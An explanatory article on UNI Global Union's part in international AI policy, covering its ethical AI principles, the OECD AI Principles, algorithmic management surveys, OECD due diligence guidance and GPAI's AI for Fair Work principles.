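# UNI Global Union in international AI policy: the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the ILO, the UN and the AI summits

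## What UNI Global Union is and how trade unions take part in international AI policy

UNI Global Union is an international federation of trade unions in the service industries. Its affiliates organise workers such as bank tellers, cashiers, call-centre agents, postal workers, cleaners, screenwriters and IT specialists. Labour organisations call such a body a global union federation. Its members are national unions from particular sectors, and individual workers belong to it only through those unions. Since 2017 UNI has argued that workers and their unions should help decide how employers use artificial intelligence. It has made this argument where governments discuss AI, including at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards. It has also done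 so at the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which a group of governments launched in 2020, and at the international AI summits.

UNI began in January 2000 as Union Network International. At the time of its first world congress, it had about 1,000 member unions representing 15 million workers, according to Eurofound's *UNI holds first world congress* (2001). UNI's own *Millions of service workers rising together* now puts its affiliates' membership at over 20 million workers in 150 countries, across 11 sectors and four regions. *UNI*, a profile on the ITUC's website, gives the number of affiliated unions as 900.

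UNI Global Union has its headquarters in Nyon, Switzerland. Christy Hoffman, a lawyer who had been deputy general secretary since 2009, was elected general secretary at the Liverpool congress in June 2018 (Education International, *UNI Global Union elects Christy Hoffman as general secretary*). Delegates re-elected her unanimously in August 2023 (UNI Global Union, 2023), and she still held the post in January 2026 (Dludla, 2026).

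AI reached UNI's sectors early because much service work consists of speech, text and records that computers already handle. At a UNI meeting in May 2025, the ILO economist Uma Rani cited OECD surveys in which 42 per cent of finance workers and employers in several advanced economies already used AI, according to UNI Global Union's *Finance unions gather in Switzerland to confront AI’s impact on the sector* (2025). UNI Global Union's *Rising together for decent work in the digital age* (2023) had already described bots taking some calls in call centres and language models shortening others. By then Teleperformance, a large outsourcer of customer support that had signed a global agreement with UNI in 2022, had announced its own language model. Hollywood's writers and actors were on strike in the summer of 2023, partly over AI. UNI is also concerned about data workers, who label data for AI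 systems or, as content moderators, review harmful content.

Much of UNI's work concerns algorithmic management, which is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers. Typical tools log keystrokes, follow workers by camera or analyse their voices. UNI concedes in the 2023 report that employers have always set targets, but supervisors once had limited data and limited time to study it, whereas software can assess every worker continuously. It argues that algorithmic management mostly makes people work faster without reducing the time a task really needs, while generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, could raise productivity itself.

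### UNI, TUAC and the ITUC

UNI is one of three union bodies that appear repeatedly in international AI policy. The International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) groups national union confederations across all sectors. The Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) exists solely for the OECD and describes itself as the "interface for trade unions" with that organisation and its members. The three bodies' memberships overlap. For example, the German union ver.di takes part in UNI as a service-sector union, and its national confederation, the DGB, is a member of both the ITUC and TUAC.

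UNI, TUAC and the ITUC cooperate, and one can easily be credited with another's work. When the OECD adopted its AI Principles in 2019, UNI Global Union described the process as "involving the TUAC in cooperation with UNI Global Union". In its 2023 congress report, UNI wrote that it had "played a key role". Both statements can be true, but the formal channel belonged to TUAC. TUAC's *OECD Technology Forum* publicised a speech that Hoffman gave as head of UNI at the OECD's Global Forum on Technology. At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, Hoffman called for workers to have "a seat at the table", according to UNI Global Union's *UNI GS to AI Action Summit* (2025). Scoop published the ITUC's own list of demands, which included a binding ILO convention on platform work.

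Unions take part in such forums in four ways:

- TUAC gives the OECD formal advice on behalf of unions, as in October 2026, when it called for a regional action plan on AI and decent work in Latin America and the Caribbean.
- A government or an international body can appoint a union official as an expert, as in GPAI's working groups, and the official then sits in a personal capacity.
- The hosts of a conference or summit can invite a union leader to speak, which gives the speaker an audience but no right to amend the final text.
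- At the ILO, where governments, employers and workers adopt labour standards together, a union official with a worker's seat can vote as part of the Workers' Group.

### The Top 10 Principles for Ethical AI

UNI set out its demands in a short 2017 document, the "Top 10 Principles for Ethical AI". The month is uncertain. UNI Global Union's *10 Principles for Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2017) is dated 11 February, but Clarke's *Principles for AI* (2019), a sourcebook of such lists, gives December. December is more likely because UNI's bibliography includes a news article from February 2017 and a journal article from the same year. UNI's congress adopted the principles in Liverpool in 2018.

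UNI wrote the document mainly for union negotiators, who were to put the principles into practice through collective bargaining, which is negotiation between a union and an employer that ends in an agreement on pay or conditions. Social dialogue, a term common in OECD and ILO texts, is broader. It includes consultation as well as negotiation, among unions, employers and often governments, and it need not end in an agreement. A government can therefore promise social dialogue on AI without giving any union a right to bargain over it. UNI also wanted a global convention on ethical AI, which it called "the most viable guarantee for human survival", as quoted in the OECD's catalogue entry, *Top 10 Principles for Ethical AI*. The entry carries a disclaimer that the OECD does not endorse the document. The International Social Security Association's summary, *Ethical artificial intelligence* (2018),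 opens with "OECD" as if it were the source, though the text below names UNI as the author.

The most concrete demands in UNI Global Union's *Principales 10 principios relativos a la Inteligencia Artificial Ética*, the Spanish edition of its principles for ethical AI, concern decisions about individual workers. Principle 1 (transparency) gives workers the right to be consulted on the development and introduction of AI systems and to appeal to a human being against a system's decision. UNI adds that open source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for transparency, because even open code can be too complex to follow. Principle 2 is an "ethical black box" that, like a flight recorder, would store what a system did and on what basis. Principle 4, which UNI calls "human-in-command", keeps machines legally classed as tools. It would let workers see and control the data that AI systems generate,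 and demand an explanation when an employer uses AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal. Principle 5 requires checks for bias by gender, race, age or sexual orientation.

In principles 6 and 7, UNI wants the wealth from AI shared broadly, and it wants companies that displace workers to offer them retraining or other posts, with help from governments. It also wants all workers, whatever their form of employment, to have social security and access to lifelong learning. The principles include an odd proposal that developers build into AI systems an algorithm named "8798", after the ILO's conventions 87 and 98 on the freedom to organise and to bargain. A system that failed the algorithm's test would have to shut down. UNI did not explain how software could recognise a breach of the freedom of association.

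The remaining principles go well beyond the workplace. UNI wants AI to serve "people and planet" (3), legal responsibility to rest with a person and never a robot (9), and states to ban lethal autonomous weapons (10). For global governance (8), it proposed international and regional bodies that would include trade unions alongside developers, employers, researchers and lawyers. Under UNI's plan, these bodies could only recommend compliance procedures.

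None of this binds an employer until a union writes it into an agreement or a legislature makes it law. Clarke makes the same complaint about all 22 documents in the sourcebook, most of which came from bodies with a stake in selling or using AI. UNI's list reflected 11 of the 50 principles in a checklist for responsible AI, while Google's reflected 7 and the European Parliament's 16.

### What the principles would require of a call centre

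Suppose a call centre buys software that listens to every call and gives each agent a weekly score out of 100 for speed, tone and adherence to the script. Agents who stay below 70 for a month receive a warning, and repeated warnings lead to dismissal.

Under UNI's principles, the employer would have to consult the agents before switching the software on and explain in terms they can follow what the score measures, even if the supplier claimed the formula was a trade secret. The employer would also have to record what went into each score, let agents see their data, and check the software for bias against groups such as older workers or women. An agent who lost a promotion over a score of 62 could demand the reasons and have a person review the decision. If a chatbot later took over the simple calls and the company needed fewer agents, it would have to offer them retraining or a route into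 other work.

The employer could still listen to every call, because the AI principles set no limit on the amount of monitoring. For personal data, UNI refers to a companion list, *Top 10 Principles for Workers’ Data Privacy and Protection*. It is also unclear whether the AI principles would prevent software from issuing the first warning by itself. A strict reading of "human-in-command" might rule that out, but the specific right in the text is to appeal afterwards.

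UNI's 2023 recommendations are stricter on both points. Monitoring must be proportionate to a legitimate business need, and the parties should look for less intrusive means. A human must make every decision about discipline or the pace of work, and digital monitoring should lead to discipline only for egregious or illegal conduct. The employer must also give notice early enough for an assessment of safety, job security and privacy. In the call centre, these rules would end the automatic warning and, in most cases, discipline for a low score.

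### The turn to bargaining over technology

UNI had put bargaining at the centre of its case by the time over 100 union leaders met in Nyon on 11 November 2024. According to UNI Global Union's *Unions gather to share, learn and strategize on AI’s “perils and promises”* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize, told them that "just saying no to technology is not a viable strategy". He argued that unions that bargained only over wages and conditions would lose in the long run. They should also negotiate over technology, and they needed their own experts to do so, since employers and their consultants already had them.

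Several affiliates described protections they had won. After a 148-day strike, the Writers Guild of America West had won a contract that, by its account, stops studios from replacing writers' work with AI. At Deutsche Telekom, the works council, a body that employees elect to deal with management, had agreed guidelines that forbid using AI to analyse employees' mental or emotional states. Sylvia Ramos of the Communications Workers of America (CWA) cited a contract at the Associated Press. According to CWA, the news agency may use generative AI only with employees' direct involvement and oversight, and may not use AI to dismiss anyone, eliminate a position or cut benefits.

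These clauses are more exact than the principles of 2017, and they have force where they apply. National unions and a works council negotiated them, rather than UNI, and the accounts come from the union side. UNI's role has been to spread them. Its European arm helped build a database of AI clauses in collective agreements, which Global Deal's *Responsible adoption of artificial intelligence through collective bargaining* recommends as a source of examples. UNI has also negotiated a global agreement of its own with the French bank Crédit Agricole. A manager at the bank told the finance meeting of May 2025 that the agreement lets employees use collective bargaining to identify and limit the harmful effects of new technology. At the same meeting, Arne Håstein of Norway's finance union said negotiating on AI was not straightforward. The union and the employers had set up a joint forum to work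 out what an agreement could contain.

Hoffman's recent interviews follow the line of the Nyon meeting. In Brookings' July 2025 podcast *Workers must have a seat at the AI bargaining table*, she argued for a union role in decisions about AI. She gave a fuller list of demands in a late 2025 interview, Eco-Business' *Q&A*. She said workers want notice and a say in how employers use the technology, who gets training, and what happens to safety and jobs. She also asked for a shorter working week and for taxes on AI companies in proportion to the effects of their products. She was much less enthusiastic about retraining than UNI had been in 2017, saying that workers "don't have confidence in the retraining obsession", and she did not mention the ethical black box. In January 2026, according to Dludla, she warned that job losses would accelerate that year and that private companies would capture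 the gains from AI while society paid the costs.

Hoffman also says that agreeing would benefit employers, because new technology in Germany has worked better when staff helped to introduce it. She cited no study in the interview. A harder problem is that a right to bargain over AI is of little use to workers without a union, and by her own figure American unions represent only 10 per cent of workers. She says technology companies should support easier unionisation if they want to avoid a "catastrophic pushback against AI". Sofia Scasserra, an Argentine researcher who also works for the commerce union FAECYS, had proposed a different response in Nyon. She said many of the changes were happening where no unions exist, so the international labour movement should set an agenda for each sector and region and lobby governments and global institutions directly.

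## The OECD: the AI Principles of 2019 and the work that followed

The OECD AI Principles of May 2019 were the first intergovernmental standard on AI. UNI helped prepare them through TUAC, which gave a UNI official one of its two places in a 55-member expert group. Governments then drafted and adopted the final text, which includes a commitment to a "fair transition" for workers but no right to bargain over AI.

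### How the OECD drafted the principles

In May 2018 the OECD's committee for digital policy agreed to form a group of experts to work out what the principles should cover, according to the background notes in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD's list of members has 55 names, 33 of them from governments and the European Commission. Four members, including people from IBM and Microsoft, came through the OECD's business committee. Another 13 were invited experts, including staff of OpenAI and DeepMind. Civil society had two members and the internet technical community had one.

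TUAC's two members were Anna Byhovskaya, its senior policy adviser, and Christina Colclough, UNI's director for platform and agency workers, digitalisation and trade. Kelly Ross of the AFL-CIO, the American union confederation, also contributed through TUAC but was not a member.

The group met in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019 and in Dubai that February. The committee then used the group's final document to draft a Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March. Ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019. A month later, G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it.

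After the first meeting, TUAC had set out its aims in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It asked for human-in-command requirements with a right to an explanation, much as UNI had in its Top 10 Principles. It also wanted money to help workers keep or change jobs, bias checks on machine-learning systems, and compulsory testing. TUAC complained that many policy proposals "start and end with education and training" and that some debates ignored collective bargaining.

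No public record shows which words in the Recommendation came from Byhovskaya or Colclough. The OECD credits the experts as a group in its account of the drafting, and on adoption day Colclough said only that she was "proud to have been part of this work with TUAC", according to UNI Global Union. The two may well have influenced the references to social dialogue, which is a standard union demand. But the unions were not the only possible source, since the German member of the group came from the federal labour ministry and OECD labour ministers had already issued a statement on inclusive labour markets in 2016.

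### What the unions asked for and what they got

Most of the labour provisions are in paragraph 2.4. It asks governments to work towards a "fair transition for workers" as AI spreads, including through social dialogue and measures such as training throughout working life, support for people who lose their jobs, and access to new work. It also asks them to work with stakeholders to promote the responsible use of AI at work, make jobs safer and better, and "aim to ensure" that the benefits are broadly and fairly shared.

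Other provisions apply to "AI actors", a term that includes any employer that deploys AI. These actors should respect "internationally recognised labour rights" and make people aware that they are dealing with an AI system, including in the workplace. People adversely affected by a system should be able to challenge the outcome, using plain information about the factors and logic behind it.

The wording leaves governments a lot of discretion. It treats social dialogue as only one possible means to a fair transition, and that dialogue need not include bargaining. The operative text never mentions trade unions, although TUAC and UNI said the principles recognised them as a relevant stakeholder. It defines stakeholders as everyone involved in or affected by AI.

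TUAC and UNI published nearly identical statements on the day the OECD adopted the Principles. TUAC's *OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence calls for a “fair transition”* lists the same union concerns as UNI's statement, which also quotes Hoffman and Colclough. The table compares their demands with the 2019 text.

| Demand by TUAC and UNI | OECD text of 2019 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fair transition through social dialogue | Governments should take steps towards it, with social dialogue as one means | Included |
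| Transparent algorithms, for example where price-setting affects platform workers' pay | General information about AI systems and a chance to challenge outcomes; nothing on pay | Softened |
| Liability where machines affect workers' health or autonomy | AI actors "should be accountable" according to their roles; no liability rule | Softened |
| Protection of workers' data and standards for monitoring performance | General respect for privacy and data protection; nothing on monitoring workers | Data softened, monitoring missing |
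| Action on bias in human resources | General non-discrimination and management of bias; nothing on hiring | Softened |
| Stronger bargaining and co-determination rights | Respect for recognised labour rights; no new or stronger rights | Missing |
| Negotiation over the goals of technology from the outset | Governments should work with stakeholders; nothing on negotiation with employers | Missing |
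| Measuring and sharing productivity gains | Governments should aim for broad and fair sharing of benefits | Sharing softened, measurement missing |

Co-determination means a right for employees' representatives to share in a company's decisions. Some of these demands were for later policy, so their absence from the principles does not prove that TUAC proposed them in the expert group and lost. A short text covering every use of AI was also unlikely to include detailed rules on hiring. The omissions still matter in a workplace like the call centre described earlier. Under the principles, the employer should tell agents that software is scoring their calls and enable them to contest a bad score. It would not have to consult them before buying the software, and the principles would not prevent it from listening to every call.

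### The 2024 revision

Ministers revised the Recommendation on 3 May 2024 without changing the commitments to a fair transition and social dialogue. Paragraph 2.4 of the current *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2019) has two additions. Support for displaced workers now includes social protection, and the responsible use of AI at work should improve the quality of public services as well as jobs. The OECD (2024) had proposed both additions in a report to its Council just before the ministers met.

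Other changes to the Principles had mixed consequences for workers. Companies' risk management should now cover risks to labour rights. "Human agency and oversight" replaced "human determination" as an example of a safeguard, which brings the text a little closer to the unions' idea of human-in-command. People can now expect information about the data a system used, as well as its logic, but only "where feasible and useful", a qualification that was not in the 2019 version. The Principles still do not mention collective bargaining.

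The same OECD report partly supports TUAC's 2018 complaint about training. Governments had reported over 200 initiatives under paragraph 2.4, mainly to teach skills, and many of the programmes were for people who would develop AI systems. Efforts to monitor AI's effects on jobs and help workers through the change appeared "limited to date". The OECD concluded that governments also needed to do more to implement labour-market regulation on the use of AI at work.

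In its statement to the 2024 ministerial meeting, which the OECD issued as a Council document, TUAC (2024) called for stronger social dialogue on the digital transition. According to the OECD's *About AIGO*, TUAC takes part in the working party on AI governance and nominates members of the OECD's wider network of AI experts, as do the business, civil-society and technical groups. This partly meets the unions' 2019 demand for representation on the OECD's AI observatory. Union leaders also hold a consultation before each annual ministerial meeting, most recently in Helsinki in March 2026, as TUAC (2026) reported. Unions can therefore comment early and often, but governments make the decisions.

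### A "regulatory framework" without legal force

Hoffman welcomed the principles in 2019 as "a much needed regulatory framework for national governments". That description is too strong if it means enforceable rules. OECD Recommendations are not legally binding, unlike OECD Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain. A worker who loses a job to AI therefore cannot sue a government under the principles for failing to provide a fair transition. Governments that adhere to a Recommendation make a political commitment and are expected to do their best to carry it out. In its 2019 notes, the OECD credited such texts with "great moral force".

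Hoffman may have meant a framework for governments to use when they regulate, since she added that the principles underlined "the need for action". Colclough came closer to the principles' real status when she said unions must now use them to hold governments accountable.

There is still a good case for soft standards. The OECD went from forming an expert group to adopting a text in about a year. By December 2023, all 38 OECD members and eight other countries had adhered to it, including the United States, Brazil, Egypt and Singapore. So many governments would be unlikely to agree as quickly to binding rules on AI at work. The ILO's Convention No. 193 on platform work binds the states that ratify it, but the ILO adopted it only in June 2026.

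Soft standards can also become part of law. The OECD's 2024 report lists Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye among the countries that drew on the principles in their national strategies. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which binds its parties, use the OECD's definition of an AI system.

That evidence is weaker for the labour provisions. A definition is useful to legislators in any field, so adopting it is little evidence that they wanted a fair transition. The AI Act imposes legal requirements on certain AI systems used in recruitment and decisions about work, but the OECD does not trace those rules to paragraph 2.4. Its clearest example on worker participation is Spain's Charter of Digital Rights, under which workers' representatives should take part in decisions about a company's digital transformation. The OECD cites it as a measure that fits the principle,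 without showing that the principle caused it.

### Hoffman's speeches and UNI's database

Hoffman put bargaining first when she spoke at an OECD consultation on AI in the labour market on 10 April 2024. She said workers would not see the benefits of AI "unless they are at the bargaining table" (UNI Global Union, 2024). She wanted unions to negotiate pay, retraining, fair discipline and limits on intrusive monitoring. In her view, unions and employers already knew how to reach such agreements, and the main obstacle was that too few workers were covered by one. She therefore called for fewer barriers to organising and more sectoral bargaining, in which one agreement covers employers across an industry. Ministers revised the AI Principles three weeks later but added nothing on either point, though the consultation was part of the OECD's employment work and its digital committee handled the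 revision.

At the OECD's Global Forum on Technology in September 2024, Hoffman discussed the history of the Luddites, the English textile workers who resisted mechanical looms. UNI Global Union's *Hoffman at OECD tech forum* (2024) reports that she described them as a popular movement to protect local jobs that failed largely because it had no political or organised power. She contrasted them with her own experience in the 1980s, when she worked on a lathe in a unionised factory and the company brought in numerically controlled machines. The union could negotiate over safety, job security and training, and Hoffman helped negotiate her first clause on new technology in 1982. She found the new machine "liberating" because it took over the heavy physical work.

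The factory example supports bargaining, but it is a favourable case. Hoffman acknowledged that she had not feared for her job because the machine extended what she could do rather than replacing her. A call-centre agent whose employer wants a chatbot to take the calls is in a much weaker position. Hoffman's proposals at the forum partly addressed this problem. She suggested wage subsidies funded by taxes on income from capital, incentives for companies to retrain their own staff, and a requirement to consult workers' representatives before introducing technology.

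UNI also supplied practical material to the Global Deal, a joint initiative of the OECD and the ILO to promote social dialogue. The Global Deal ran a focus group on AI at work from March to October 2024, and Massimo Mensi of UNI was among the presenters. The Global Deal also recommends UNI's database of collective agreements. According to the OECD's *Social dialogue and AI*, the database was a small collection of 23 agreements from various sectors and countries, sorted under eight topics. Negotiators can find wording in it on matters that the AI Principles cover only in general terms. The article also lists a similar collection by Public Services International, the global union federation for public services. It carries a disclaimer that its opinions are not necessarily the OECD's.

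### How common is algorithmic management?

The OECD gave unions much broader evidence in February 2025, when it published a survey by Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) of 6,047 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The survey covered 15 uses of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, from drawing up schedules to tracking location and penalising poor performance. A firm counted as an adopter if it used software in at least one of these ways, whether or not the software used AI.

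The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that 90 per cent of managers in the United States said their firms had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 per cent in the four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan. Three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more tools. Sixty per cent of managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds of those who used them had at least one concern. The most common concern, reported by 28 per cent, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision, and 27 per cent said workers' health was inadequately protected.

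TUAC cited the survey at the OECD's ministerial meeting that June as evidence that "90% of US firms now use algorithmic management tools". It also demanded that employers be legally required to discuss AI with unions (TUAC, *Trade Unions Call for Worker-Focused Economic Reform at OECD Ministerial Council Meeting*, 2025).

The share of managers whose firms use the software can differ from the share of firms that use it. If one large company with 90 managers uses it and ten small companies with one manager each do not, 90 per cent of the managers work for a firm that uses it, but only one firm in 11 does so. The OECD calls its data representative, so the difference may be much smaller than in this example, but TUAC should have said that 90 per cent of the American managers reported such tools at their firms.

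The OECD encouraged the mistake. Its policy brief switches between managers and firms, and the abstract of *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, by Milanez and colleagues, refers to a survey of "over 6 000 firms". The OECD's *AI and work* page is worded more carefully, stating that 90 per cent of managers "indicate that their firms provide" a tool.

TUAC also described the tools as systems that monitor and evaluate performance, although a firm counted as a user even if it had only scheduling software. This makes little difference in the United States, where adoption was about 90 per cent for each type of tool, but it would matter in the European countries, where only 35 per cent of managers reported tools for evaluation.

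Other surveys have produced much lower figures. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, cites one in which 14.5 per cent of firms used algorithmic management and another in which it affected 42.3 per cent of EU workers. It attributes the OECD's higher numbers to broader definitions. The surveys also differed in their respondents and question wording, so none of these figures can be used to check the American result directly.

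The findings on consultation may be more useful to unions than the headline figure. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025) noted that 63 per cent of firms claimed to consult workers but mostly consulted managers. TUAC welcomed the researchers' support for social dialogue, including collective bargaining, but said their recommendations still fell short of full protection. At a roundtable with business representatives in June, TUAC (2025) asked the OECD to give countries concrete guidance on the measures needed.

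### The dispute over guidance for companies

The OECD's next major text on AI, the Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI (OECD, 2026), explains how multinationals that supply, develop or use AI should identify harm, prevent it and help put it right. The guidance is voluntary and builds on the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises. TUAC commented on the drafts, as did business and civil-society groups.

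The OECD published the guidance on 19 February 2026, and TUAC was disappointed with it. TUAC's main objection, set out in *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, was that the OECD had chosen not to specify risks and the action each required. TUAC had expected concrete examples that unions could compare with a company's conduct. It called the guidance "little more than a collection of broadly available information". It also objected that the text reduced engagement with workers to information and consultation, and did not acknowledge the role of collective bargaining.

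The OECD said it took a "risk-agnostic approach" so that the guidance would "remain evergreen" as knowledge and policy changed. It argued that many other frameworks already list AI risks and that each company should set priorities according to its own circumstances. It also pointed out that all its members, as well as 17 partner governments and the EU, had backed the guidance, and it promised an online tool with examples of use.

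TUAC overstated parts of its case. It said the guidance made no reference to the risks that AI poses to workers in the workplace, but the text mentions workers monitored by AI systems and harmful labour practices in data preparation. The guidance also recommends more than informing and consulting unions. Its chapter on practical steps advises companies to develop or review their policies with the active participation of unions, and to have a plan that lets stakeholders, including unions, "assess and monitor" how the company carries out those policies.

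TUAC has the better argument on the main point. A company that reads about "labour risks during data annotation and content moderation" learns that these risks exist but learns little about what pay, hours or psychological support would be acceptable. The OECD could include this detail and still keep the document current by updating examples separately, as it plans to do online. OECD Watch makes a similar criticism on behalf of civil-society groups in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, but it considers the guidance useful and recommends citing it in complaints about harm from AI. Governments that adhere to the guidelines for multinationals have national contact points to handle such complaints, so the guidance can put some pressure on a company even though it is voluntary.

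TUAC discussed data workers again on 3 November 2026, at an OECD policy dialogue on social protection and development. It called for stronger labour rights throughout the AI value chain and warned that platform workers and data annotators face obstacles to freedom of association, according to TUAC's *Technology and digital policy*. UNI is also concerned about these workers, but TUAC made this intervention.

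## The Global Partnership on AI and the AI summits

Trade unionists took part in the Global Partnership on AI as individual experts, and GPAI originally had no formal channel for unions like the one TUAC has at the OECD. No UNI official appears on the 2020, 2021 or 2022 lists of GPAI's working group on the future of work. Christina Colclough held a labour seat on the steering committee, but by then she was running her own organisation. UNI's clearest appearance at an AI summit was Hoffman's panel in Paris in February 2025.

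### How GPAI chose its experts

Canada, France and 13 other founding members, including the United States, India and the European Union, launched GPAI in June 2020 to put the OECD AI Principles into practice through research and applied projects. By late 2022 it had 25 members.

Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), experts took part as individuals and did not represent any organisation or country, so a union could not send a delegate in its own name. A member government could nominate up to three people, and anyone with relevant expertise could apply directly. Governments appointed the experts for three-year terms and had to seek a balance among science, industry, unions, civil society and international organisations. Membership created no legally binding obligations. GPAI's task was to apply existing principles and leave the writing of high-level norms to others.

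The steering committee had 12 seats, six for governments and six for experts. One of the expert seats was for a labour or trade union representative, who had to convey the views of all the experts, not only those from unions. A single objection could force a vote, in which a proposal needed a two-thirds majority to pass. If all 12 members voted, the labour representative would need four allies to block one. The GPAI Council, made up of representatives of GPAI's members, had final authority.

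### Who spoke for labour

The working group on the future of work had 27 experts in its first year, according to GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2020). The only union official among them was Oliver Suchy, head of the digital workplace department at the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB). He joined three of the six subgroups, including the one on working conditions.

The group began by collecting examples of AI in workplaces, and asked in its questionnaire whether workers or their representatives had helped to design each system. From the first 53 examples, it concluded that companies needed more dialogue with unions and employers' organisations about AI. The finding was tentative because the group had looked for varied cases rather than a representative sample, and many respondents were committed to developing AI.

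Unions were still a very small part of the group a year later. GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2021) counted 34 experts, of whom 25 came from science, seven from industry, one from government and one, Suchy, from a trade union. GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2022) counts three trade unionists among 36 experts but lists four: Suchy, Nicolas Blanc of the French confederation CFE-CGC, Jenny Grensman of the Swedish Association of Graduate Engineers and Johan Moesgaard Andersen of the Danish metalworkers' union.

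Some of these unions may be affiliated to UNI, but that would not have made their officials UNI's representatives. The *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* for 2022 lists the experts in all four of GPAI's working groups, and none of them is from UNI either.

UNI's closest link to GPAI's leadership was Colclough, who had been one of TUAC's two members in the OECD's expert group while working for UNI. By November 2020 she was running the Why Not Lab, which works on workers' digital rights, according to Carnegie Council's *L'IA comme outil d'autonomisation des travailleurs, avec Christina J. Colclough* (2020). At GPAI's Montréal summit that year, Joanna Shields, who chaired the plenary of experts, called her the "newly elected labour and trade union representative" on the steering group. A biography published by SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, lists her as a member of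 the steering group in 2021, but she is not on the 2022 list of experts.

The OECD's profile *Christina Colclough* classifies her under trade unions and credits her with writing the union movement's first principles on workers' data rights and the ethics of AI, evidently the two lists that UNI published. The steering committee therefore had a member who had helped to create UNI's positions. Her seat gave labour representation but did not make UNI a participant, because she no longer worked there and held the seat as an individual.

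### The "AI for Fair Work" principles

The working group's most important project for unions was a set of ten principles for AI in the workplace, published in November 2022. In *AI for Fair Work Report*, Cant, Graham and colleagues (2022) tried to turn the OECD's general principles into standards that an employer could meet or fail. GPAI paid for the work. The researchers came from the Oxford Internet Institute and its Fairwork project, which rates working conditions on digital platforms.

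The researchers argued that earlier debates on AI ethics had mostly reflected the interests of managers, owners and shareholders, and they designed their consultation to correct this. Four of the ten members of the project's advisory group came from unions. The researchers first reviewed existing research and principles, a collection that grew to 311 items, and discussed a first draft with the working group. They then interviewed 21 people for an hour each. Their breakdown accounts for only 20 of them: eight from unions or other workers' organisations, five from the private sector, four from academia and similar backgrounds, and three from public bodies. A focus group of four people followed, and a survey in August and September 2022 received 117 responses.

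It is unclear whether UNI was among those consulted. The interviewees included people from international trade union confederations, but Cant and colleagues do not name most of them. Fairwork mentions Uber, Microsoft, the ILO and the global union federation for transport workers as examples of the organisations involved, but does not mention UNI.

The ten principles ask employers to do the following:

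1. Respect basic labour rights, including the right to bargain collectively, and pay a living wage.
2. Check labour standards among suppliers, including the people who label data for AI systems, and use their buying power to improve them.
3. Explain to workers how AI systems affect them and how the systems can fail.
4. Audit systems for discrimination for as long as they are in use.
5. Give workers reasons for decisions, a way to appeal and a remedy, and correct the process that led to an unfair decision.
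6. Collect only the personal data that the work strictly requires.
7. Prevent software from setting an unsafe pace of work, and respect the right to disconnect.
8. Use AI to improve jobs, and look for alternatives before making anyone redundant.
9. Test systems properly before introducing them, and involve workers in design and testing.
10. Advance workers' collective voice, above all through collective bargaining.

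Much of this, such as the right to an explanation and the checks for bias, resembles UNI's 2017 principles. The sixth principle goes further than UNI's AI list because it restricts monitoring itself. Under it, employers should not collect data on private conversations, emotions or health, or track workers' activity in excessive detail. They should gather data to improve the work, not to discipline workers or tighten control over them. The researchers also wanted "red lines", under which an employer should not use any system with which it could not meet the principles, whatever the system's benefits.

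Cant and colleagues differed from UNI on the value of human oversight. UNI recommended in 2023 that a human make every disciplinary decision. Cant and colleagues cited studies in which human supervisors failed to correct an AI system's mistakes, and others in which explaining the system's reasoning made people more likely to trust it blindly. A supervisor may lack the time or skill to check a decision, or may have an interest in approving it. They thought workers would be better protected if the person affected could challenge the decision and have it overturned.

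The two approaches are compatible, and the 2017 UNI principles already included an appeal to a human. But an appeal comes after the decision, and a worker on a temporary contract may be afraid to make one. The evidence against human oversight is strongest where the reviewer merely approves what the software recommends, and weaker where a manager investigates the case independently and has the authority to reject the software's conclusion.

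### What "collective worker voice" requires

The researchers treated the tenth principle as the means of carrying out the rest. They argued that earlier statements of AI ethics had rarely changed practice because they offered no way to settle conflicts of interest once discussion turned to details. In their view, collective bargaining could settle these conflicts, as long as it continued after the system was in place. They rejected the view that technology is a matter of "managerial prerogative", which management may decide without negotiating.

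Where a union represents the workers, the employer should:

- use collective bargaining to put all ten principles into practice;
- review its overall use of AI with the union regularly;
- negotiate whenever it introduces a new AI system, gives a system a new function or substantially modifies an existing one;
- help the union to obtain the information and expertise it needs to bargain.

If no union represents the workers, their employer should consult them anonymously about AI every year and whenever it introduces or substantially changes a system. It should share the findings with all workers and give the findings significant weight in its decisions. Workers in every workplace should be able to communicate with each other unsupervised, for example through an online forum for remote staff. Employers should not obstruct workers who want to organise.

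The researchers' example of successful bargaining came from ver.di, a German affiliate of UNI. The union took part in negotiations at H&M's stores over radio-frequency tags, which let a shop track its stock electronically. It sought to prevent the technology from making the job less skilled, intensifying the work or giving managers unwarranted control. Individual shop workers would probably not have obtained such terms.

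In the call centre described earlier, the employer would have to negotiate with the union before buying software to score every call. It would have to negotiate again if an update allowed the software to detect anger or stress in an agent's voice, although the sixth principle should rule out that function. Without a union, the agents could object in an anonymous survey, but the employer would decide. The tenth principle is therefore much weaker in workplaces without a collective agreement, where most of the world's employees work. The researchers recognised this gap and recommended that governments support bargaining at company and sector level and give unions a right of access to workplaces.

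This was much closer to what TUAC and UNI had wanted in 2019 than the OECD AI Principles were. But the report contains only the personal opinions of the experts involved, so GPAI's member governments did not commit to any of it.

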